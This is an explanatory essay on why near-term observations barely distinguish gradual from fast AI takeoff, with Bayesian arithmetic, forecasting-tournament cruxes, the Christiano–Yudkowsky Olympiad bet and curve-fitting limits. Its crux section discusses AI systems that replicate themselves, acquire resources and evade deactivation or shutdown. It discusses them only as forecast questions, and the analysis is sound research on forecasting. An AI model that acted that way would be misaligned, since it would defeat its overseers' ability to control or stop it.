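# Why near-term observations often fail to tell gradual from abrupt AI futures

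## The two views and how evidence could separate them

Researchers disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change society. Those who hold the gradual view expect its effects to spread over decades, as those of electricity did, because people, firms and institutions adapt slowly and AI developers need feedback from the real world. Those who hold the fast view expect AI progress and its effects to accelerate sharply once AI systems can automate AI research. The disagreement matters to governments because preparing for a sudden acceleration could do harm if the transition is slow, while slow preparations would come too late if it is sudden.

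The dispute has been hard to settle by observation because both camps expect much the same for the next few years. A new record on an AI test, or another year of ordinary economic growth, may not change anyone's mind. How much such an observation should count depends on exactly what each camp claims.

### The gradual view

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the gradual view its best-known statement in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply a minor effect. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, that decides its own future.

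In their argument, AI changes the economy through four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change laws. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can proceed, and the economy changes only at the last one.

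The essay, which Kapoor and Narayanan also ran on their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, uses electrification as its model case. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had almost no visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they rebuilt whole factories around production lines. That came with new ways of organising, hiring and training workers, which firms could discover only by trying them.

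The need for real-world use also slows invention. Developers of self-driving cars improved their software, which let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for the next improvement. Safety concerns limited how far each round could go beyond the last, and the process took over two decades. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours.

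The weaker of this view's two claims is that AI research has its own bottlenecks, including the cost of computing power, the need for real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. Kapoor and Narayanan allow that they could be wrong about this, and that AI might come to improve itself without such limits, with some discontinuities in its effects. Their view depends mainly on the other claim, that products and diffusion would still move at human speed even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

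Recent statements keep this core. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. With this condition, the framework describes the world before any such discontinuity and leaves open how probable one is. Narayanan added that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. That November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) again argued that the bottleneck is human and organisational change more than AI capabilities.

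### The fast view

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. They later answered the essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within the next 2 to 10 years, and call this their biggest disagreement with the gradual view.

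In this account, the loop begins inside the companies that build AI, which know how to use their own systems and face few regulatory obstacles. AI takes over part of the research, the research produces better AI, and the better AI takes over more of the research. Slow adoption in hospitals or law courts does not delay this process, because the research does not depend on those institutions. Once the companies have superintelligent systems, they can use them against the remaining obstacles, including bureaucratic ones.

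The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, also doubts that adoption elsewhere will be so slow. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace and the most cautious ones matter less. Many doctors, for example, already consult chatbots about treatment plans without any decision by their hospitals. Self-driving cars needed two decades, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The group infers that the delay reflects how inefficiently present AI learns from data, which could improve. This reply is fairly strong for driving but weaker for something like a drug trial, where much of the delay comes from waiting to see how patients respond, and a faster learner would have to wait too.

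*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary from the newsletter Second Thoughts, distinguishes the two views by where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, the decisive progress happens in relative isolation in a research laboratory, while for Narayanan and Kapoor, each advance depends on lessons from actual use of the previous one.

In this debate, "abrupt" refers to a fast rate of change rather than a discontinuity. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a gradual increase in automated AI research was more likely than a single discontinuous moment. The AI 2027 team agreed, replying that "there are no discontinuities in our model". They compared their forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Similarly, a capability that goes from doubling once a year to doubling once a month never skips a level, but it then makes twelve years' worth of the old progress in a single year.

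The endpoint of AI progress matters as much as the shape of the curve. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the two camps published in Asterisk in 2025, defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, including learning and adapting, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed, or stopped being useful, if developers built and deployed such a system within the next decade. The AI 2027 camp thinks strong AGI is more likely than not to arrive in that time.

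### Time horizons and growth curves

Much of the evidence concerns how AI capability grows. One common measure of capability is the time horizon. An AI system with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours indicate how difficult the tasks are, and the system itself may need only minutes to complete them.

Three kinds of curve come up again and again:

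- Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A one-hour horizon that doubles every six months reaches four hours after a year and sixteen after two.
- Superexponential growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 30 months, so in practice something must bend the curve before then.
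- Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The moment when the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten is its inflection point.

Neither view is tied to a particular capability curve. Exponential growth in capability is compatible with the gradual view, whose main claim is about what happens after the capability exists. Someone who holds the fast view can also expect exponential growth for years before it becomes superexponential.

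### How far an observation should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for changing a belief in the light of evidence. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on the fast view against the gradual view before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under the fast view divided by its probability under the gradual view. A ratio above 1 favours the fast view, a ratio below 1 favours the gradual view, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the observation is.

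Suppose someone starts at even odds and treats the two views as the only candidates. An observation ten times as probable under the fast view as under the other moves the odds to 10 to 1, which gives the fast view a probability of about 91%. An observation only 1.1 times as probable moves them to 1.1 to 1, or about 52%.

Weak evidence can add up. Ten independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.1, have a combined ratio of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, which raises the probability to 72%. About 24 such observations would match the single observation with a ratio of 10.

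The 72% figure assumes that the ten observations are independent. Suppose instead that scores on ten different tests rise in the same year because one developer trained one large model with more computing power. Anyone who has seen the first score rise can more or less predict the other nine, whichever view is right. For each observation, we should multiply by its ratio given all the earlier ones, and for these nine that ratio is close to 1. The ten together count as about one observation, so the probability is 52%, not 72%. Most real collections of evidence probably fall somewhere between these two cases. A long run of headlines about AI progress may add very little evidence beyond the first.

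### Worldviews as families of hypotheses

The calculation needs a probability for the observation under each view, but neither view comes with such numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor described what they took to be the median outcome and did not try to quantify probabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they report that the AI 2027 team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025. When the team presses them about 2035 or 2045, they decline to answer because they think such scenarios make sense only within the other worldview. The AI Futures Project had to guess their timetable from a historical analogy they had used, the 50 to 100 years between industrialisation and electrification.

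People who hold the fast view disagree about when strong AGI will arrive, and three of them have moved their dates later without giving up the view. In the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median year for strong AGI is 2030, Thomas Larsen's is 2033 and Lifland's is 2035. When *AI 2027* appeared months earlier, they had given 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively.

A worldview is therefore better understood as a family of specific hypotheses, each with its own date and speed. Its probability for an observation is an average over the family, in which each member counts in proportion to how plausible it is within the view:

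P(observation | view) = sum over all members of P(member | view) × P(observation | member)

Here is an example of the averaging, with invented numbers. Suppose the observation is that AI progress speeds up noticeably within two years. The fast view has three equally plausible versions, in which research automation comes soon, somewhat later or much later. They give the observation probabilities of 80%, 30% and 10%, which average 40%. The gradual view has two equally plausible versions. In one, capabilities advance quickly but their effects lag, and the observation has a probability of 30%. In the other, research on AI methods is also slow, and the probability is 10%. The average is 20%.

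Now suppose the speed-up happens. If the fast view consisted only of its "soon" version, the likelihood ratio would be 80/20, or 4, and someone at even odds would move to 80% confidence in the fast view. With the late versions included, the ratio is 40/20, or 2, and the same person moves only to 67%, because the speed-up is less likely under those versions.

Within the fast view, the same observation shifts the probabilities much more. The "soon" version rises from a third of that view's probability to two thirds, and the "late" version falls to 8%. People can therefore learn a lot about when an acceleration would come, if one is coming, but only a little about whether one is coming. Public arguments over AI forecasts often treat these as the same question.

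### Three ways for evidence to fail

Sometimes an observation is about equally probable under both views. After OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged. They predict slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they argued in their guide that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how many people accept their view. One product release is indeed weak evidence. But the likelihood ratio also depends on how probable an observation is under the fast view. A ten-year stall in capabilities would be very improbable under that view, so it would favour the gradual view, even though the gradual view never depended on a stall.

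A second problem is that the two views may give quite different probabilities to some fact, but the available measures may be too poor to show whether it is true. Suppose true acceleration over some period has a probability of 80% under the fast view and 20% under the gradual view, a ratio of 4. If the available measure is right only 60% of the time, a reading of "accelerating" has a probability of 56% under the fast view and 44% under the gradual one, and the ratio drops to about 1.3. Someone who started at even odds would then give the fast view a probability of 56%, instead of the 80% they would give it if they knew the acceleration was real. Better measurement can fix this problem, but it can't help when both views make an observation equally probable. Narayanan and Kapoor think the problem is already serious, because the camps disagree widely about the present as well as the future,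 including how fast AI is spreading now.

Finally, people may adjust their view after seeing a result by adding an assumption that would have led them to expect it. Bayes' rule requires the probability that the view gave to the observation beforehand, and a probability that someone works out afterwards will nearly always look high.

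## Attempts to find near-term disagreements

In July 2025, people from the two camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years at a workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Kapoor attended from the gradual side and Larsen from the AI 2027 team, along with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They were surprised to find none.

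Carlini then drafted the joint statement that appeared in Asterisk that November, and Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised it until all of them accepted it. A statement of common ground leaves out whatever its authors couldn't agree on. Even so, the two camps reach the same prediction for different reasons surprisingly often.

### Shared predictions, different reasons

Both camps expect AI to remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Until then, AI will take over particular tasks, and the people who did them will probably switch to others. Similarly, when AI automates one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up, but not dramatically. AI 2027 describes this as a phase that ends when AI can do the remaining parts too, which may happen somewhat before strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone can build strong AGI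 in a laboratory at all, because they think developers need feedback from the real world.

The camps also agree about benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. Both think it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI will match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. But Kapoor and Narayanan think these benchmarks have poor construct validity, which means that a high score is weak evidence of the ability being tested. An AI system might fix every bug in a test set and still be unable to replace a software engineer. Kapoor and Narayanan expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. AI 2027 accepts that scores overstate real usefulness, but by less, and treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Perfect scores would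 therefore surprise neither side. The two sides disagree about the size of the gap between scores and real work, which more scores can't measure.

Ordinary tasks may remain difficult for AI even then. None of the authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI system could not reliably book a flight to Paris on a normal website. They mean as reliably as a travel agent, who may choose an inconvenient departure time but won't send the customer to London by accident. An AI system can do well on average and still occasionally make a worse mistake than any human would. The AI 2027 authors think such flaws will probably disappear within ten years, and plausibly within five. Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to last much longer.

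Much of this agreement depends on cautious wording. Two people can both call an outcome possible, or say it wouldn't surprise them, when one gives it a probability of 25% and the other 75%. If it happened, the likelihood ratio would be 3, which is fairly high for this dispute. The authors gave no probabilities for their near-term predictions, so some useful disagreements may have gone unnoticed. One may be over the forecast that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, which the AI 2027 authors accept "only barely".

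They also agreed that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did when they wrote, with humans still doing most things and AI unable to discover new science independently. The prediction about science already fits badly with events in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which a large team of AI agents had found. Since both camps made the forecast, its failure is little evidence for either view.

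The statement ends with a call for metrics that could distinguish the two futures before they arrive, and the authors wrote that they were continuing to work on some together. Such a metric would have to take different values under the two views within a few years, and the workshop had failed to find a disagreement of that kind.

### An experiment with forecasters

Two years before the workshop, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a similar but larger exercise and quantified the result. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The exercise was about risk, not takeoff speed. The two are related, but someone who thinks humans will keep control of the AI can expect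 a very fast takeoff and little risk.

Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, and nine of those were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with the concerned group's change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

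Opponents fairly often work together without converging. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects in other fields. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% found the question too complicated for a yes or no.

The institute mainly wanted to find cruxes, meaning questions that would mostly be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Participants and staff came up with about 250, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising few dozen. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, ranks these questions by two measures.

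Value of information is the amount that one person expects to learn from the answer. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event that the question asks about. Then:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D measures how far a new probability p is from an old probability q. It is zero when the two are equal, so a question has no value if neither answer would change the estimate.

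Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If this happens, their estimate of the risk rises to 28%, and otherwise it falls to 15.7%. With base-10 logarithms, the value of information from asking whether AI will show this by 2030 is 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217. The question provides about 2% of that, and it is still a good question by the study's standards.

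Value of discrimination compares two people. It is the amount by which they can expect their disagreement to shrink:

VOD = disagreement now − [w × disagreement if C + (1 − w) × disagreement if not C]

Here the disagreement between two people is D from the first to the second plus D from the second to the first. The researchers calculate the weight w, a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, by taking the geometric mean of their odds. If the result is negative, the two people can expect their disagreement to grow.

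### The best shared crux

The question that did most to reduce disagreement between the groups was whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild.

In the pair of participants for whom this question had its median effect, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the answer is yes, the sceptic would barely move and the concerned participant would go up to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If the answer is no, the concerned participant would come down to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. The sceptic gave "yes" a 15% chance and the concerned participant gave it 31.5%, so w is about 22%. On average, their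 disagreement would fall by 5.35% on the logarithmic measure, leaving about 95% of it in 2030. The institute converts the 5.35% into a fall of 1.2 points, from 22.7 to 21.5. A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives a fall of about 1 point.

The numbers are small partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose two people put the risk at 20% and 2%, and both give some event a 50% chance. If it happens, they will move to 30% and 3%. If it doesn't, they will move to 10% and 1%. The gap becomes either 27 points or 9, which averages to 18, the same as now. When both people give an event the same probability, the average gap can grow in some cases but can't shrink, because a consistent person's present estimate is the average of the estimates they might move to. So two people can expect a question to bring them closer only if they already disagree about its answer, and two camps that expect the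 same next few years can't have a good near-term crux.

The table shows some of the questions from Rosenberg and colleagues. For each question, it gives each group's median forecast and how much a median pair could expect their disagreement to change on learning the answer.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities by 2030 | 25% | 1% | −5.35% |
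| The computing power needed for a top benchmark result falls 100-fold within a month, by 2030 | 15% | 2% | −1.43% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year, 2023–2030 | 25% | 10% | −0.09% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030 | 65% | 70% | +1.01% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics by 2030 | 10% | 20% | +1.64% |
| The world economy grows more than 15% in a year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | +5.34% |
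| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates by 2030 | 20% | 3% | +10.33% |

The mathematics question included the Millennium Prize problems, so AI has already met its condition, years before the deadline. By the participants' forecasts, this should hardly change their estimates of the risk. Faster US growth would not have changed the median estimate in either group. Some participants saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk, and others thought 4% growth was too close to past experience to mean much.

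The question about 15% growth is the closest in the study to the dispute between the gradual and fast views. The two groups' forecasts did not overlap, running from 15% to 75% among the concerned and from 0.1% to 11.2% among the sceptics. It was still a bad crux for existential risk, because people disagreed about what such growth would imply. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. One argument for "less likely" was that AI would have to be fairly controllable to produce so much growth. This problem mostly disappears in a dispute about takeoff speed, and the question would be excellent there if we didn't have to wait until as late as 2070 for the answer. Because of this difference, the figure of 1.2 points shouldn't be applied to takeoff speed, which the study did not measure.

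Other answers do resemble the dispute over takeoff. The concerned group gave a median probability of 88%, and the sceptics 90%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a delay because some tasks would still need people, robotics would progress slowly and anything new takes time to deploy, which are reasons Narayanan and Kapoor might also give.

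Each group had eleven people, so the exact ranking of most questions could easily be due to chance. Participants also spent only about ten minutes on most questions. They considered one event at a time, and several surprising events together might change their minds more than the separate figures suggest.

### When short-run forecasts did differ

The study grew out of a larger tournament in 2022, where 169 domain experts and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity. The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion had not materially moved either group.

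Some of those forecasts can now be graded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. For the results AI achieved on three benchmarks, experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

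Each of these four results favours the experts by a ratio of between 2 and 4. Multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1, but the results are far from independent, since they all reflect the same general improvement in language models. Together they are probably not much stronger evidence than the strongest one alone. They also concern only AI benchmarks. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy did not correlate significantly with their views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that nothing would change. This rule was hard to beat because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which offer few chances to tell a good theory from a bad one.

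### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who argued about takeoff speeds in 2021, had already bet on the Mathematical Olympiad. Both expected explosive change in the end, so neither held the gradual view. Christiano thought AI would first have large and growing effects on the economy, so that the explosion would continue a visible trend, while Yudkowsky expected much less warning.

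Yudkowsky and Christiano had great trouble finding something to bet on. Yudkowsky listed events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet until the end was already close. They did manage to identify one disagreement, over whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) recorded his probability as under 8% and Yudkowsky's as over 16%.

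In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano accepted that the answer was yes. If Christiano's probability is taken as exactly 8% and Yudkowsky's as exactly 16%, the likelihood ratio is 2, or one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. An observer who had thought the two men equally likely to be right would now give Yudkowsky a two-thirds chance. If AI had failed, the ratio in Christiano's favour would have been only 92/84, or about 1.1, because both men had expected failure.

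Christiano had also written down how a gold medal would change his own views. His probability of a "hard takeoff" would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. These changes would multiply his odds by about 2.3 and 2, which is about as large an update as the bet implied. But he would update somewhat less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, and this is what happened. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. A different set of problems might have been more informative.

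Another reason to think a ratio of 2 is too high for the theories themselves is that it compares the forecasts of two people, and Christiano admitted that neither had thought carefully about the question. He called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, with little bearing on whether progress is continuous in areas where many people are already investing. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* suggested a ratio of about 1.05. That may be too low, but the true figure for smooth against sudden takeoff is probably nearer to 1 than to 2. Even at a ratio of 2, reaching odds of 16 to 1 would take four independent wins like this one, and the two forecasters had found only one thing to bet on.

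### Theories with no near-term prediction

Yudkowsky added his 16% when someone asked for a number, and it did not follow from his theory of takeoff. It is therefore unclear whether it is fair to judge such a theory by near-term results.

A theory about what happens once AI can automate AI research may place no limits on what AI earns or which contests it wins before then. Similarly, a theory of how avalanches start implies nothing about how much snow will fall this winter. Someone who holds it would forecast snowfall from weather records like anyone else, and a bad forecast wouldn't count against the theory. The theory allows any amount of snow, but that doesn't make every amount equally likely. Supporters of the AI theory can therefore object if a critic invents a vague near-term forecast for them and then marks them down because a rival's precise forecast came true. They would base their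 near-term forecasts on other beliefs. If the rival shares those beliefs, both sides assign the same probability to what is observed, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Consciousness researchers have met the same difficulty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes a collaboration in which some experiments test one theory directly, while supporters of the other theories may need extra assumptions (auxiliary hypotheses) to make any prediction. They then have little confidence in the prediction, so its failure is only weak evidence against their theory.

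But making no prediction also has a disadvantage. Suppose a rival theory implies an 80% chance of some development, people without that theory would have given it 25%, and it happens. This favors the rival theory by a likelihood ratio of 3.2. People whose theory implied nothing about the development were not wrong, but they have no successful prediction to offset the rival's.

A theory of sudden takeoff also has near-term implications, because AI can't transform the world suddenly if it has already mostly transformed it. Suppose a supporter of the theory expects AI revenue to level off before takeoff somewhere between $1 billion and $10 trillion a year, and considers each of the four tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Once revenue passes $100 billion, half of those possibilities are ruled out. This favors, by a ratio of 2, the view of someone who had always expected AI to earn tens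 of trillions a year before takeoff. The supporter could answer that AI was always obviously going to earn $100 billion, and that the real limit is above $1 trillion. That position is consistent, but it only postpones the test, and the supporter now needs a reason for putting the limit there.

The objection to invented forecasts is sound when judging a theory alone, but anyone deciding what to expect has to compare whole sets of beliefs, including the guesses people add where their theory implies nothing. A large AI industry counts heavily against versions of the fast view in which AI matters little until just before takeoff. It does not count against AI 2027, which predicts that AI will first become at least as important as the internet. The gradual view implies little about how good AI will become at mathematics, so an Olympiad gold medal did not count against it, and another year without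 one would not have counted in its favour.

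## Why short data series cannot show which growth curve is true

Growth curves with completely different futures can be almost identical over a few years. This limits how much people can learn by looking at the shape of past AI progress instead of betting on single events. If capability were clearly growing faster than exponentially, or clearly levelling off, this would tell us something about the next decade.

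### Four curves and their growth rates

A growth rate is the proportional increase per unit of time, and the doubling time is about 0.69 divided by that rate. In the table, y is the growing quantity, t is time, and the other letters are positive constants.

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | y = B·e^(kt) | k, constant | No limit, but finite at every date |
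| Logistic | y = L / (1 + A·e^(−kt)) | k(1 − y/L), falling towards zero | Levels off at the ceiling L |
| Double-exponential | y = B·e^(c·e^(gt)) | cg·e^(gt), rising exponentially | Overtakes every exponential, but finite at every date |
| Hyperbolic | y = C / (T − t)^q | q / (T − t), rising without limit | Infinite at date T |

The double-exponential and hyperbolic curves are both superexponential, but only the hyperbolic curve doubles infinitely many times before a finite date, T. Hyperbolic growth arises when the growth rate increases with the quantity itself, for example if more people produce more inventions, which let the population grow faster. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, treat T as a sign that some new mechanism will take over around then.

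The four curves differ in how their growth rate changes, so telling them apart requires measuring that change, which is harder than measuring the growth rate. Two points are enough to estimate a growth rate, but estimating a change in it takes at least three. The length of the series also affects the estimate of the change more strongly. If the same number of equally accurate points covers twice as long a period, the uncertainty about the growth rate halves, while the uncertainty about its change falls to a quarter.

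### How far a logistic curve falls below its exponential

Early on, the 1 in the logistic formula is tiny compared with A·e^(−kt), so the curve starts out as the exponential E = (L/A)·e^(kt). Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential gives:

y / E = A·e^(−kt) / (1 + A·e^(−kt)) = 1 − 1 / (1 + A·e^(−kt)) = 1 − y/L

The ratio of the logistic curve to the exponential is 1 minus the fraction of the ceiling reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the logistic curve is 10% below the exponential. At the inflection point, where it reaches half the ceiling, it is 50% below.

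If each measurement can be wrong by a factor of 1.5 to 2, which is plausible because AI capability is hard to measure, a 10% gap between the curves would be too small to detect. The gap reaches a factor of 1.5 only when capability is at a third of its ceiling, and a factor of 2 at the inflection point. If capability doubles every four months at first, it takes about 13 months to get from 10% of the ceiling to the inflection point, so the slowdown would be well under way before a single measurement could reveal it.

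Averaging many measurements helps tell an exponential from a logistic curve, but nobody knows the starting exponential in advance. Fitting an exponential to points from a logistic curve gives a slightly slower exponential, which hides part of the gap between the two kinds of curve.

In some cases even perfect data could not show which growth curve is true. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs S-shaped curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and then slow down. Two such curves with ceilings of 1 and 5 can coincide completely until the lower one starts to slow, so even infinitely many error-free observations before that point could not distinguish them. A logistic fit estimates the ceiling from early data by assuming that the growth rate falls linearly as the quantity rises. If growth doesn't slow that way, the estimated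 ceiling reflects the logistic formula more than the data.

### When shrinking doublings become visible

Acceleration can be just as hard to notice. Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then n doublings take:

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

However many doublings we add, their total time stays below 40 months, so the series reaches infinity at month 40. The series lies on a hyperbolic curve with a q of about 6.6. The table compares it with constant 4-month doublings.

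| Months | Growth with shrinking doublings | Growth with constant doublings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10.4 times | 8 times | 1.3 |
| 24 | about 415 times | 64 times | 6.5 |
| 36 | about 3.8 million times | 512 times | 7,400 |

The gap between the curves after a year is smaller than the assumed measurement error. It exceeds a factor of 1.5 after 14 months and a factor of 2 after 17 months.

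These gaps can be converted into likelihood ratios if we assume that measurement errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the standard deviation is a factor of 1.5, a measurement at month 12 that lands exactly on the accelerating curve is only 1.24 times as likely under that curve as under constant doublings. If the standard deviation is a factor of 2, the ratio is 1.08. For a measurement exactly on the accelerating curve at month 24, the ratios are about 40,000 and 38, respectively.

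The ratios at month 24 are too optimistic because they compare curves specified in advance. Someone with only the first year's data would see growth of 10.4 times and could explain it by a constant doubling time of about 3.5 months. That exponential stays within 11% of the accelerating curve for the whole year and is only 15% too low at month 15. But by month 24 it gives growth of 109 times instead of 415, and by month 36 about 1,140 times instead of 3.8 million.

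A second year of good data would probably reveal this acceleration, but a milder one could stay hidden for longer. If each doubling took only 3% less time than the last, the series would be 1.4 times as high after two years as one with a constant doubling time, although it would also reach infinity after about 11 years.

### How a ranking of curves can reverse

Analysts usually choose among curves by fitting each one to the data and comparing the remaining errors. With a short series, which curve fits best may depend on small decisions they make.

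A dozen points may contain much less information than a dozen independent ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's data, in which AI systems attempt the same task several times. If the attempts were independent, all of a system's attempts at a task would have had the same result in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Ten attempts with a correlation of 0.5 between their results contain about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Successive AI systems from one company also share methods and training data, so one lucky choice of test tasks can raise several points on the graph together.

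A logistic curve has one more parameter, or adjustable constant, than an exponential. An exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic curve can never fit worse than the best exponential. Statisticians therefore add a penalty for each parameter, but the penalties differ. With 15 points, the Akaike information criterion favours the logistic curve if it reduces the sum of squared errors by at least 12.5%, while the Bayesian information criterion requires 16.5%. If the reduction is 15%, the first criterion selects the logistic curve and the second selects the exponential.

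The scale on which an analyst measures errors can matter even more. Suppose two AI systems have time horizons of 1 minute and 100 minutes. Curve A gives 1 and 120, while curve B gives 3 and 100. The sum of squared errors in minutes is 400 for A and 4 for B, so B fits better. On a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios, A fits better because it is never wrong by more than 20%, while B is wrong by a factor of 3 for the first system. The logarithmic scale is the better choice if errors are proportional to the quantity measured, as they probably are for time horizons. The raw scale gives nearly all the weight to the last few points. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to raw time horizons, and they acknowledge that their fit is not directly comparable to METR's, which fits an exponential to the logarithms.

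Finally, the analyst has to decide where the series starts. Hüsler and Sornette compared exponential and hyperbolic growth in world population. From 1850 to 1965 the hyperbolic curve fitted better. From 1970 to 2008 they couldn't distinguish the two, and preferred the exponential because it was simpler. Their carbon dioxide data fitted both curves about equally well from 1850 to 1954 and from 1959 to 2009. But the fitted exponential grew 0.66% a year in the earlier period and 1.6% in the later one, so a single exponential could hardly describe both. The acceleration was visible only when the two periods were considered together. This comparison is imperfect, because the earlier figures came from ice cores and the later ones from air samples.

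### Fit within the data and prediction beyond it

A curve that fits a sample of data extremely well can still predict poorly beyond that sample, and disputes about the future of AI depend on such predictions. Sandberg and colleagues quote a 1998 warning from Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who had tested forecasting methods on simulated data: "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification."

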